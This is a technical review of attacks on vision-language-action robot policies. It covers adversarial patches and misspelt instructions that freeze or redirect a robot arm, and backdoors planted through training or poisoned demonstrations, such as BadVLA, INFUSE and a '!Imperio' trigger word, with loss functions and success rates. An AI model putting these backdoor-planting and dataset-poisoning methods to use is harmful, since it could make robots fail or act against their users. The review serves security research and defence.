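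Some of the failures on OpenVLA have little to do with optimisation. Placing the unmodified picture in the scene raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. On the Long tasks, the robot failed 46% of the time with no patch, 67% with the unmodified picture and 80% with the black-box patch, so adding the unmodified picture accounted for more than half of the increase.

Their other measure is closer to control. Attack precision is the average share of control steps at which the robot carried out the chosen action:

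$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}}{T^{(i)}}$$

On OpenVLA, the robot took the attacker's chosen action at 82.0% of steps with white-box patches and 67.3% with black-box ones, compared with 25.0% without an attack. The rates under attack were 18 to 19 points below the failure rates. The chosen action was apparently to stand still, since Han and colleagues describe the result as freezing.

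Making a robot stand still is unusually easy for an attacker, because the same command works at every step. A patch that forces one fixed action can stall the arm or drive it forward, but it can't make the arm grasp, lift and release an object.

### Redirecting the arm with a misspelt instruction

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that change only the instruction. In the main example, the user wants a bowl on the stove, but the robot puts it on a plate. The altered instruction has to read as a slightly misspelt version of the original, and it may not mention the plate or correct the command. Successful versions typically differed from the original by three or four characters.

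The attacker can't touch the weights, the scene or the robot. To find a working misspelling, though, they have to query the policy with many instructions and run the robot repeatedly from the same starting position. The search uses the policy as its own guide. For a given picture $o$, it compares the action under a candidate wording $\tau$ with the actions the policy produces when told outright to use the plate or the stove:

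$$\ell(\tau, o) = \max\left\{0,\ d_{\text{plate}}(\tau,o) - d_{\text{stove}}(\tau,o) + \mu\right\}$$

The distances $d$ are small when the actions are alike, and $\mu$ is a safety margin, so a low loss means the arm is clearly acting as if told to use the plate. The researchers then test the best candidates in full runs and add the pictures from those runs to the set they use to score the next candidates.

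An attack counts as successful only if the bowl ends up on the plate and not on the stove. Attack success rates on nine VLAs in LIBERO ranged from 82.8% for VLA-0, which writes its actions as text, to 97.5% for π0.5. These rates are much higher than one would expect from the six-stage example, for two reasons.

The attack success rates leave out every episode in which the policy failed the original task or couldn't do the attacker's task when asked directly. This is reasonable for studying the mechanism, but it overstates how well the attack works on weaker models. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4% of cases, so the attack's 91.8% success rate against it means success in at most about 64% of all cases. For π0.5, the attack succeeds in at most about 89% of all cases.

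The final test also uses the same episode and starting state as the search. The rates therefore measure how often someone can find a misspelling that works in a scene they can rehearse exactly, but not whether it would still work if, for example, the stove were five centimetres to the left.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also looked for where the misspelling takes effect inside π0.5. When they restored the internal representation of the misspelt destination to its normal value, the first movements no longer resembled those for the plate. Restoring the representations of words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect. The policy seems to keep the rest of the command and swap the destination for another familiar one. Ordinary spelling correction cut the attack's success rate on the Goal tasks from 95.1% to 31.8%, and mapping each instruction to the nearest command on a fixed list cut it to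 7.4%.

### Changing what the robot writes before it acts

Some newer VLAs produce an intermediate plan and then act on it. Their developers argue that this improves generalisation and lets people see what the robot is about to do. Huang and colleagues tested three such models. MolmoAct draws a path for the gripper, GraspVLA puts a box around the object it will grasp, and InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words.

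They first tested whether the plan affects what the robot does. They gave GraspVLA a plan for one object and an instruction naming another. The arm picked up the object in the plan in 94.2% of runs, as often as it succeeds normally, and never picked up the one in the instruction. When they hid the instruction, the arm still succeeded 92.6% of the time, so the instruction has little effect once GraspVLA has drawn its box. In MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the plan and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

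Their attack, TRAP, is a white-box patch on the table. The attacker knows which objects will be there but not where. To get training targets, the researchers run the same model on the attacker's instruction and record the plan $r^*$ and the actions $a^*$ it produces. They then optimise the patch $\delta$ so that the model writes that plan, and performs those actions, in response to the user's instruction $I$:

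$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log P(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t},\, o+\delta,\, I) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}\right]$$

A run counts as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task.

| What the patch was optimised for | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Actions only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
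| Plan only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Plan and actions | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

On GraspVLA, patches optimised for actions alone never worked. The model's plan may have given some protection here, because a patch that leaves the plan's bounding box on the correct object has to override the model's actions at every step. If the patch moves the box, though, the rest of the movement follows with almost no further interference.

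InstructVLA behaves differently. With the plan-only patch, it wrote the attacker's subtask, but the arm mostly repeated one movement, and the success rate was no better than for random noise. A monitor that read only the written plan would have flagged a task the robot wasn't carrying out. The plan can still help a defender, who can compare it with the instruction before the arm moves, but it doesn't reliably show what the arm will do.

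A weak attack can also leave the robot following neither the user nor the attacker. MolmoAct largely followed the user when the patch covered about 1.9% of the picture, hardly moved at 2.6%, and increasingly followed the attacker with larger patches.

### Correcting the attack as the robot moves

TRAP computes its patch from recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task undisturbed. Under attack, the arm takes a slightly different route, so the recorded action may no longer be right. For example, if the gripper has stopped three centimetres short of the knife, it will grasp nothing when it closes as recorded.

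Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, address this with a method called TRACO. It needs the weights and a simulator, and it repeats the following loop:

1. Run the robot with the current perturbation and the user's instruction.
2. Find how far the gripper kept close to a successful route for the attacker's task. The last matching point is the frontier.
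3. At the frontier and at earlier matching points, ask the same model what it would do there with a clean picture and the attacker's instruction.
4. Adjust the perturbation so that the model produces those actions under the user's instruction, then run the robot again.

With $\bar\ell_F$ for the average error at the frontier and $\bar\ell_P$ for the average error at the earlier points, each round minimises

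$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\bar\ell_F(\delta)^2 + \bar\ell_P(\delta)^2\right]$$

Squaring gives more weight to whichever error is larger. The earlier points matter because one perturbation has to work for the whole run, and a change that fixes the grasp can spoil the earlier reach. Selecting points this way reduced the share of rounds that lost progress the attack had already made from 21.9% to 7.7%.

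In LIBERO, Ye and colleagues tested five VLAs that between them use action tokens, direct regression and flow matching. As in TRAP, success means completing the attacker's task. When the attack could change every pixel slightly, as FreezeVLA does, TRACO raised average success from 46.9% to 85.2%, and from 43.2% to 75.9% on object layouts it hadn't trained on. Patches, which need only access to the scene, improved much less, from 46.6% to 53.5%. On one model, OFT, TRACO's patches did slightly worse than the older ones.

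The method can also start from TRAP's objective. On InstructVLA, doing so raised success from 64.0% (80 of 125 runs) to 72.8% (91 of 125). Success on new layouts rose by a similar amount, so the improvement may well be real, but a difference this size could also be due to chance.

Refreshing the targets accounted for only part of the improvement. On a model that follows π0's design, the whole-image attack succeeded 43.6% of the time with fixed targets, 58.4% with refreshed targets at random points, and 89.2% with refreshed targets at points chosen by progress. Keeping states from earlier rounds lowered the 58.4% to 36.4%. In contrast, adding pictures from earlier runs helped Puthumanaillam and colleagues in their search for misspellings, possibly because they use the stored pictures only to rank candidates, which they then try out in full, whereas TRACO has to fit a single perturbation to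 all the stored states at once.

### From a forced action to a completed task

In Wang and colleagues' tests, forcing one movement to zero made OpenVLA fail almost every time. Patches that match the recorded actions of another task made Huang and colleagues' three models complete that task in 5.5% of runs, and Ye and colleagues' five models in 46.6%. The models and tasks differ, so the definition of success doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, a failure rate near 100% doesn't show how often an attacker would get the outcome they chose.

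Completion rates are easier to interpret in one respect, because robots often fail without an attack but almost never do the attacker's task by accident. In Ye and colleagues' LIBERO tests, the average completion rate with random noise was 0.1% or less.

Attack success rates often fall further when the attacker's assumptions stop holding. Huang and colleagues rephrased the user's instruction on the task that was easiest to attack. The success rate fell from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA but stayed at about 71% on MolmoAct, which plans with a path instead of words. TRACO didn't solve this problem. When the wording changed, the success rate of its TRAP-based patches on InstructVLA fell from 72.8% to 19.6%, though its whole-image attacks on the LIBERO models lost only four points.

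Covering the central tenth of the patch reduced TRAP's success to 20.0% on InstructVLA, 2.8% on MolmoAct and zero on GraspVLA. This matters because the patch lies under the objects the robot is handling, which could cover part of it.

Huang and colleagues also tried to make one patch produce the same behaviour under several instructions. When the instructions named objects in the scene, the patch succeeded 25.0% of the time on InstructVLA, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 0.7% on MolmoAct. The rates rose to 65.0%, 21.0% and 35.7% respectively when the instructions didn't fit the scene, such as picking up a box that wasn't there.

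An attacker therefore has to know roughly what the user will ask for and prepare a patch for that request. They also have to choose a task the policy can already do. TRAP, TRACO and the misspelling search all take their targets from the policy's behaviour under a different instruction, so they only redirect existing skills. An attacker who wants a behaviour the policy has never learned might prefer a backdoor such as BackdoorVLA, which works through training.

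### When feedback helps the robot and when it helps the attacker

The robot's ability to correct itself from each new picture might seem to protect it against being steered. Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound that helps to show when this is true. Let $\delta_K$ be the distance, after $K$ steps, between the attacked robot's state and the state of a robot properly carrying out the attacker's task. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the error in the attacked robot's action at step $k$, compared with what the attacker's task requires. If small changes in state and action have only limited effects, then

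$$\delta_K \le L\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\alpha^{K-1-k}\,\varepsilon_k$$

The constant $L$ limits how strongly an action changes the state, and $\alpha$ limits how much an existing deviation can grow in one step. An error made ten steps before the last action contributes about a tenth of its original size if $\alpha$ is 0.8, but can contribute six times its original size if $\alpha$ is 1.2. A slipping grasp can break the assumption that effects are limited, so the bound is more useful for explanation than for prediction.

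The same inequality would hold with the user's task as the reference. Feedback shrinks deviations from whatever goal the policy is acting on. A single corrupted frame leaves the user's goal in place, so the arm can return to it. When Han and colleagues removed the patch in a test on a physical arm, the robot resumed its task. A misspelt destination, by contrast, is part of the input at every step, so if the bowl slips on its way to the plate, the policy picks it up again and carries on.

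Puthumanaillam and colleagues checked this by saving the pictures from an attacked run and giving them to the policy again, once with the user's instruction and once with the attacker's. For most of the run, the actions under attack were closer to the ones the policy chose for the attacker's instruction. The difference was clearest where the two tasks required different movements.

Feedback makes attacks harder for someone who works only from recordings. On the Goal tasks, a misspelling search on fixed pictures succeeded 54.8% of the time against π0.5, compared with 95.1% for the full method. Running the policy in a simulation of the scene removes much of this difficulty, and open weights give the attacker the policy but not the simulation.

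TRACO depends on the victim policy's ability to recover from disturbances. At each new state, it queries the policy for how to continue the attacker's task, and Ye and colleagues note that a policy that recovers poorly gives poor guidance. Policies that handle disturbances better may therefore be easier to redirect, though none of these groups tested that directly.

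## Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

An attacker who trains a policy can teach it to misbehave when a trigger appears, then hand over the finished checkpoint and wait, whereas a patch or a misspelt instruction has to work against a policy that was trained honestly. The attacker might be a company that robot owners pay to train a model, or a stranger who uploads a policy to a public hub. Later researchers usually compare their backdoors with *BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025).

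### Training in two stages

BadVLA splits the policy into a perception module, a language backbone and an action module. In OpenVLA's perception module, it trains the projector, the small network between the vision encoders and the language model. The training is meant to make the projector react strongly to the trigger but treat every other image as before.

In the first stage, they freeze everything except the perception module and keep an untouched copy of the model as a reference. For each training picture $x_i$ they make a second version, $T(x_i,\delta)$, with the trigger $\delta$ added. With $f_\theta$ for the features the model computes and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference copy, they minimise

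$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f_\theta(T(x_i,\delta))-f_\theta(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

The first term keeps the features of a clean picture close to the reference. The second is subtracted, so the loss falls as the features of the triggered picture move away from those of the clean one. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Before this training, the features of clean and triggered pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the trigger barely changed them. Afterwards the similarity was 0.21.

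The second stage freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the policy on clean demonstrations with an ordinary behaviour cloning loss.

Suppose the trigger is a red mug. When there is no mug, the backbone receives roughly the features it would get from a projector without the backdoor. It has learned the right movements for those features, so the policy behaves normally. When the mug appears, the features are unlike any in the second-stage training data, and the arm does whatever the network happens to output. The developers never paired the mug with a wrong movement, so anyone who inspected the second-stage data would find only good demonstrations.

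They also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the separation term, the average attack success rate dropped from 98.8% to 1.2%. Without the term that ties clean features to the reference, the backdoor still worked, but average clean success fell to 74.2%, and to 38.3% on the Long tasks. Without the second stage, the robot failed every task, with or without the trigger. The first stage therefore doesn't produce a working policy by itself, even though its loss includes a term meant to preserve normal behaviour. The clean training in the second stage has to restore that behaviour.

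### How reliably the trigger works

The developers tested OpenVLA on the four LIBERO task groups with a block of coloured pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers. Each cell below gives the range across the four groups, except in the last column, which gives averages.

| Trigger | Clean model, trigger present | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
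| Block | 95.0–98.3% | 95.0–96.7% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Mug | 93.3–96.7% | 95.0–100% | 0–5.0% | 97.8% |
| Stick | 95.0–96.7% | 93.3–100% | 0–5.0% | 96.1% |

A mug on the table has little effect on the clean model's results, so the failures come from the training.

For the block on the Long tasks, the ASR formula gives

$$\left(1-\frac{0}{96.7}\right)\cdot\frac{95.0}{96.7} = 0.982$$

The trigger worked in every run. The attack success rate (ASR) is 1.8 points short of 100% only because clean success was slightly below the baseline (95.0% against 96.7%). In its ablation tests, *BadVLA* lists the clean baseline for the same tasks as 95.0%, so the same performance gives an ASR of 100%.

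In the recorded paths, the triggered arm started moving normally, then drifted off its route and missed the grasp. The developers call their attack untargeted and leave attacker-chosen behaviours to future work. A gradual drift may be harder to notice than a sudden jerk, but an attacker could not deliberately make the arm hit something.

Nearly all the LIBERO success rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 runs per figure. If so, a 1.7-point drop in clean success is one more failed run, and a policy with zero successes in 60 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%. A larger test in *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) supports the main result. With 500 runs per task group in each condition, BadVLA policies succeeded 94.0% to 98.6% of the time without the trigger and never with it.

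BadVLA also tested its attack on SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv, another simulator. When picking up a Coke can, the clean model succeeded 80% of the time without the trigger and 70% with it. The backdoored model succeeded 70% of the time without the trigger and never with it, for an ASR of 87.5%. On two other tasks, picking up an object and moving one object near another, both models succeeded 70% of the time without the trigger, and the backdoored one never succeeded with it. All the task success rates are multiples of ten, so there may have been very few runs.

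One alternative to the two-stage method mixed triggered pictures with random action labels into ordinary training, and another trained the model to make its triggered actions as wrong as possible. In the comparison, both models failed every task even without the trigger. Other groups have since kept success without the trigger fairly high with simple mixed training, so these failures probably had more to do with how the comparison was set up than with any need for two stages.

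Degrading the camera image didn't disable the backdoor. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 98.8% for unaltered images, 97.7% under the heaviest JPEG compression the developers tried, and 94.1% under the strongest noise. The small decline came from worse performance without the trigger. In each task group, the reported ASR equals clean success divided by the baseline, which means the robot still never succeeded with the trigger present. Fu and colleagues also measured no triggered successes under either treatment, and they propose a purpose-built detector instead.

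### Whether the user's own fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Most people who download a policy fine-tune it on their own robot and tasks. If fine-tuning erased backdoors, a poisoned checkpoint would mainly threaten people who used it unchanged.

BadVLA tests whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning by planting one in a model for one LIBERO group and then fine-tuning the model on another. Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero on the new group. Across the twelve pairings, fine-tuning raised clean success to between 70.0% and 100%, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71.2% to 100%. The model with the 71.2% ASR had a clean success rate of only 70.0%, against a baseline of 98.3%. That gap accounts for the whole shortfall in ASR, so the figure is not evidence that fine-tuning partly removed the backdoor. As with noise and compression, all twelve figures imply that the robot never succeeded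 with the trigger in view.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They planted BadVLA's backdoor in a base model using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other tasks, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for the four usual task groups. On a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, the robot succeeded 54.0% to 67.8% of the time with the trigger present, and the average attack success rate was 31.7%.

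They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the user's fine-tuning. The projector probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' results. The original attack relies on freezing it during the second stage, and *BadVLA* doesn't specify whether it stayed frozen in the later fine-tuning tests. If it did, those tests show that the backdoor survives when the user follows the attacker's training recipe, which an ordinary user has no reason to do. The two groups also used different versions of OpenVLA and planted the backdoor on different tasks, so the projector may not be the whole explanation.

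### Hiding the backdoor in parts that hardly change

Zhou and colleagues designed their own attack, INFUSE, for an attacker who publishes a base model and then has no further contact with its users. The attacker doesn't know what data a user will train on, but can fine-tune a clean copy of the model on several sets of tasks and see which parts change.

They measure the change in each module $i$ in three ways. The simplest is the average change in its $N_i$ parameters, from $\theta^{(0)}$ before fine-tuning to $\theta^{(f)}$ after it:

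$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p=1}^{N_i}\left|\theta^{(f)}_{i,p}-\theta^{(0)}_{i,p}\right|$$

The second measure, $F_i$, gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the model's loss. The third, $A_i$, compares the module's outputs on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, because a small change in the parameters can sometimes alter what a module computes. After putting all three on a common scale, they average them:

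$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\hat{D}_i+\hat{F}_i+\hat{A}_i\right)$$

A low score means a module is stable. The vision encoders, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that processes the arm's joint positions. This makes sense, since a new robot or task requires new movements more than new ways to recognise objects.

The attacker then freezes the changeable modules and trains only the stable ones on a mixture of clean demonstrations and poisoned ones. In the poisoned demonstrations, a blue mug is in the scene and the arm makes movements $y^*$ chosen by the attacker. With $\ell$ for the error in the predicted movement and $\lambda$ for the weight on the poisoned examples, the loss is

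$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\left[\ell(f(x'),y^*)\right]$$

The table gives ASR after clean fine-tuning, using BadVLA's formula.

| Policy and test | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA with continuous outputs, LIBERO | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA with continuous outputs, physical Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

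In simulation on OpenVLA, the INFUSE model succeeded 92.2% to 98.0% of the time without the trigger mug and at most 5.4% of the time with it. Fu and colleagues tested INFUSE models after clean fine-tuning, and the robot never succeeded with the trigger present in any of the four groups.

In the physical tests, the clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks and the backdoored one 28.3%. The mug cut the backdoored model's success rate to about 5%, so it spoiled roughly a quarter of all runs, a less dramatic result than 79.8% suggests. The same caution applies to three of the four SimplerEnv tasks, where the clean model succeeded less than 30% of the time.

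To test whether the location of the backdoor matters, Zhou and colleagues trained two other versions with the same objective. Average ASR after fine-tuning was 42.2% when they altered the whole model and 10.8% when they altered only the changeable modules. The 10.8% overstates how much of the backdoor survived. On the Object tasks, the second model succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger evidently did nothing. The formula still gives an ASR of 15.3% on those tasks because the model did worse than the clean baseline both with and without the trigger.

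The backdoor's location in the model matters for INFUSE, but it doesn't explain why BadVLA's backdoor faded, because that backdoor sits in the projector, one of the modules that Zhou and colleagues found to be stable. It may have faded because BadVLA never trains a response to the trigger. BadVLA makes the features unfamiliar, and the attack works only if the backbone handles them badly. A little more training might be enough for the backbone to handle them well. INFUSE, by contrast, trains the wrong response directly. Neither group tested this explanation.

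*ATAAT* (2026) similarly argues that a backdoor can survive clean training if it occupies parameters that the new task doesn't use, because the training changes those parameters only slightly. The paper infers this from the model's structure and doesn't measure whether backdoors survive. A user who retrained those parameters more heavily could presumably disrupt the backdoor.

Zhou and colleagues also tried resetting 20% of the modules to remove suspicious changes, but the average attack success rate was still 90.4%. Compression and noise also did little. At the strongest settings, the attack success rate was 87.5% with compression and 91.5% with noise.

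INFUSE trains on movements chosen by the attacker, but its tests count failed tasks, as BadVLA's do. In the physical trial, the arm knocked over a bottle on request but failed to when the blue mug was nearby. This shows that a trigger can disable a policy long after the attacker has lost control of it, but not that the attacker can still decide what the robot does.

### A complete task from five poisoned demonstrations

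*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. The backdoor is meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when a particular cup is on the table, and instead pick up the cup and set it down on a plate. The attack succeeds only if the arm completes this sequence and the gripper then leaves the cup resting on the plate for twelve consecutive steps.

The attack was also limited to very little poisoned data. For the LIBERO Spatial tasks, it replaced 5 of 500 demonstrations, or 1%. A policy learns little from five examples, and training on the clean ones may undo what it learns. In ordinary mixed training, the updates from clean and poisoned examples conflicted 68% of the time.

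The first stage leaves the policy alone and optimises the cup. Using a renderer that supplies gradients, the attacker adjusts the cup's surface texture, position and size, written together as $\phi$:

$$\phi^\star = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_v\mathcal{L}_v+\lambda_\ell\mathcal{L}_\ell+\lambda_a\mathcal{L}_a\right]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\mathcal{R}$$

The visual term $\mathcal{L}_v$ draws the model's attention towards the cup and away from the object the user named. The language term $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ reduces attention to that object's name but preserves attention to "pick" and "place", which the attacker still needs. The action term $\mathcal{L}_a$ favours the movements in the poisoned demonstrations, and $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the texture smooth.

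In the second stage, the attacker trains the policy with two small sets of added parameters. Clean demonstrations update one set and poisoned demonstrations the other, so the 495 clean examples can't overwrite what the five poisoned ones have taught. Both sets still affect every movement, though, and a change that strengthens the backdoor might harm normal behaviour. The attacker therefore corrects each update to the backdoor parameters. If $g_t$ is the gradient from the poisoned examples and $h_c$ the gradient from clean ones, both for the backdoor parameters, the corrected direction $d$ solves

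$$\min_d\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|d-\tfrac{1}{2}(h_c+g_t)\right\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle h_c,d\rangle\ge 0,\quad \langle g_t,d\rangle\ge\beta\|g_t\|_2^2$$

The first condition rules out steps that would worsen clean performance, at least when the steps are small, and the second requires a minimum amount of progress on the backdoor. Finally, the attacker merges both sets into the policy's ordinary weights, so the user receives a single model with no separate component to find and delete.

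The robot running OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of Spatial runs with the cup present and the user's task in 95.2% of runs without it. The success rate for the attacker's task averaged 78.2% across OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 and all four task groups, ranging from 64.0% to 86.8%.

These backdoors also caused failure more often than they gave the attacker control. With the cup in view, the robots failed the user's task in 93.4% of runs on average, about 15 points more often than they completed the attacker's task. An earlier attack, GoBA, made OpenVLA-OFT fail 94.2% of Goal tasks at the same poisoning rate but achieved the attacker's chosen outcome in only 35.6%. Its robots almost always moved towards the trigger object, then failed at a later stage such as releasing it.

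Huang and colleagues report that the best earlier method reached 14.8% target success with OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial tasks when 1% of the data was poisoned. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it started from a policy already trained on clean LIBERO data, while the earlier methods started from the base OpenVLA model with a new action head. That difference could affect both clean success and target success.

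Fine-tuning on clean data weakened this backdoor without removing it:

| After the attack (OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial tasks) | User's task, no trigger | Attacker's task, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 clean training steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 clean training steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that part of the decline reflects a general loss of skill. This fits the later steps, when target and clean success both fell by about four points, but not the first thousand steps, when target success fell nine points and clean success barely changed. They tested persistence on only one model and one task group, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive a move to a different robot or new tasks.

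They also trained π0.5 for a small physical arm, using 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With a blue cup in the scene, the arm put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed the user's task in 72 (90%). Without the cup, the arm completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a clean model.

Besides supplying the bad recordings, Huang and colleagues' attacker chooses the starting checkpoint, decides which parameters each demonstration updates, and merges the result. An ordinary contributor to a shared dataset controls none of this, so the 1% figure does not show what a stranger could achieve by uploading five bad recordings. When the researchers kept the special training but used the cup's original appearance, target success on OpenVLA-OFT fell from 86.4% to 20.4%.

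In the reverse test, which used the optimised cup and a single shared set of added parameters, target success was still 68.8%, though clean success fell to 89.2%. The design of the trigger therefore matters more than the special training. This is less reassuring, because someone with access to a public checkpoint could attempt to design a trigger without running the victim's training. But the 68.8% came from a trigger optimised against the exact checkpoint that the attacker then trained, and that training may have kept the extra attention losses, which a normal user wouldn't include.

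## Poisoned demonstrations in shared robot datasets

A stranger who uploads recordings to a public dataset has no control over training, so they have to achieve everything through the content of their own episodes. If a developer trains on $N$ clean episodes and $M$ poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is

$$\rho = \frac{M}{N+M}$$

The developer then trains the policy as usual. If a certain word or object always appears with the same wrong movement, the policy can learn to connect them.

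### A trigger word on a physical arm

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested poisoned demonstrations on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. They recorded 400 clean episodes of 15 seconds each, trained on 320 of them and kept 80 for measurement.

Each poisoned episode had the nonsense word "!Imperio" added to the start of its instruction, every action replaced with the same fixed joint position, and its recording frozen at the first frame. SmolVLA was first trained on the clean episodes. Three copies were then trained further: one on the clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added, and one with three poisoned episodes added.

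Each model made 120 attempts on the physical arm, for 360 in total. Thirty of the 120 used a normal instruction, and the other 90 used one with the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end. An attempt succeeded if the brick was in the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes in training | Success, normal instruction | Success, trigger word present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
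| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three poisoned episodes, a poisoning rate of about 0.9%, were enough to make the arm fail all 90 attempts when the instruction included the trigger word. The success rate with normal instructions stayed at about 50%, so a user who never typed the trigger word would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

The clean model was never trained on the trigger word, yet its success rate fell from about 50% to 27.8% when the word appeared in the instruction. An odd word is evidently enough to disrupt SmolVLA even without poisoning. The single poisoned episode therefore accounts only for the further drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, or from 25 successes to 6.

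Bühler and Schutera also compared the joint angles each model predicted with those in the 80 held-out recordings. If $E$ is the average error, their score is

$$1-\frac{E-E_{\min}}{E_{\max}-E_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from all the conditions they tested. With three poisoned episodes, the score fell to 0.17 when the trigger word was present, because the model had learned to send the arm to the fixed position. With one poisoned episode, it was 0.94 with or without the word. The arm still moved towards the brick but usually failed to finish the task.

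A single episode therefore didn't teach the attacker's chosen behaviour. It may only have made the policy more sensitive to a word that already disrupted it. Bühler and Schutera trained one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the drop.

In the poisoned episodes, the trigger word appeared only at the front of the instruction, but it worked in every position. Its effect weakened slightly further from the start. The model trained on three poisoned episodes scored 0.05 with the word at the front, 0.18 in the middle and 0.27 at the end, where a higher score means predictions closer to normal. The arm never completed the task, wherever the word appeared.

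To use a trigger word, an attacker has to get it into the robot's instructions, but anyone who can type those instructions can already tell the robot to do something useless. The attack would matter more if the robot took instructions from text that outsiders can influence, such as messages or labels.

### From 323 episodes to a community dataset

Bühler and Schutera calculate that poisoning 1% of the roughly 22,900 episodes in SmolVLA's 481 community datasets would take about 230 poisoned episodes, roughly the number in five average datasets from the collection. The attacker wouldn't need a robot, since the method reuses existing recordings. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the attack would still work at that scale, and there are several reasons to doubt a simple projection.

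Nobody knows whether the attacker needs to poison a constant share of the data or a constant number of episodes. Bühler and Schutera cite research in which 250 poisoned samples were enough for language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If robot policies behave the same way, three poisoned episodes might be enough even among 22,900, a rate of about 0.013%. If the share matters, the attacker needs 230. Bühler and Schutera used only one size of clean dataset, so their results fit both possibilities. Repeating the test with three poisoned episodes among 3,200 clean ones would help show which is right.

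The answer may also depend on how many tasks the poisoned episodes cover. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) poisoned one episode for each LIBERO task, about 2% of the data. At half that rate, some tasks had no poisoned episode and the attack became much less effective. If this holds for community data, an attacker might need only a few poisoned episodes to target a single popular task, but more than 230 to make the trigger work on hundreds of tasks.

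The order of training also matters. Bühler and Schutera added the poisoned episodes in the last stage, after the policy had learned the task from clean data. Community recordings, however, go into pretraining, and the user then fine-tunes on clean episodes. Some backdoors that attackers planted with full control of training have faded during fine-tuning, while others have survived. A trigger that depends on three ordinary episodes might well fade.

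Finally, the developers may filter the data. A short script could easily find an episode in which the picture never changes and every action is identical. Rewriting inconsistent task descriptions would delete the trigger word, even if the developer wasn't looking for it. An attacker could record a less conspicuous episode, but Bühler and Schutera's results don't show how well that would work.

### Other goals for the same kind of attacker

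Other researchers have poisoned demonstrations to make the robot handle a particular object, carry out another task or narrowly miss its target. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present the GoBA attack in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) include BackdoorVLA in the benchmark they describe in *AttackVLA*. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds a command that suppresses the backdoor.

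| Attack | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Intended behaviour | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | Word in the instruction | 0.9% | Move to a fixed position | No successes in 90 attempts |
| SilentDrift | Dot in the camera image | 2% | Drift off course near the object | Success falls by 93.2% (VLA-Adapter) and 92.7% (π0), relative to normal |
| BackdoorVLA | Object and phrase together | 4% | Carry out another task | Attacker's task completed in 75.4% (OpenVLA), 51.6% (SpatialVLA) and 48.2% (π0-FAST) of runs |
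| GoBA | Box on the table | 10% | Pick up the box and set it down on the right | Attacker's task completed in 97.0% (π0) and 58.4% (OpenVLA) of runs |
| Pose trigger with suppression | Arm position and a tag in the instruction | 20% | Produce a chosen wrong action | First predicted action matches the target on 66–67% of frames |

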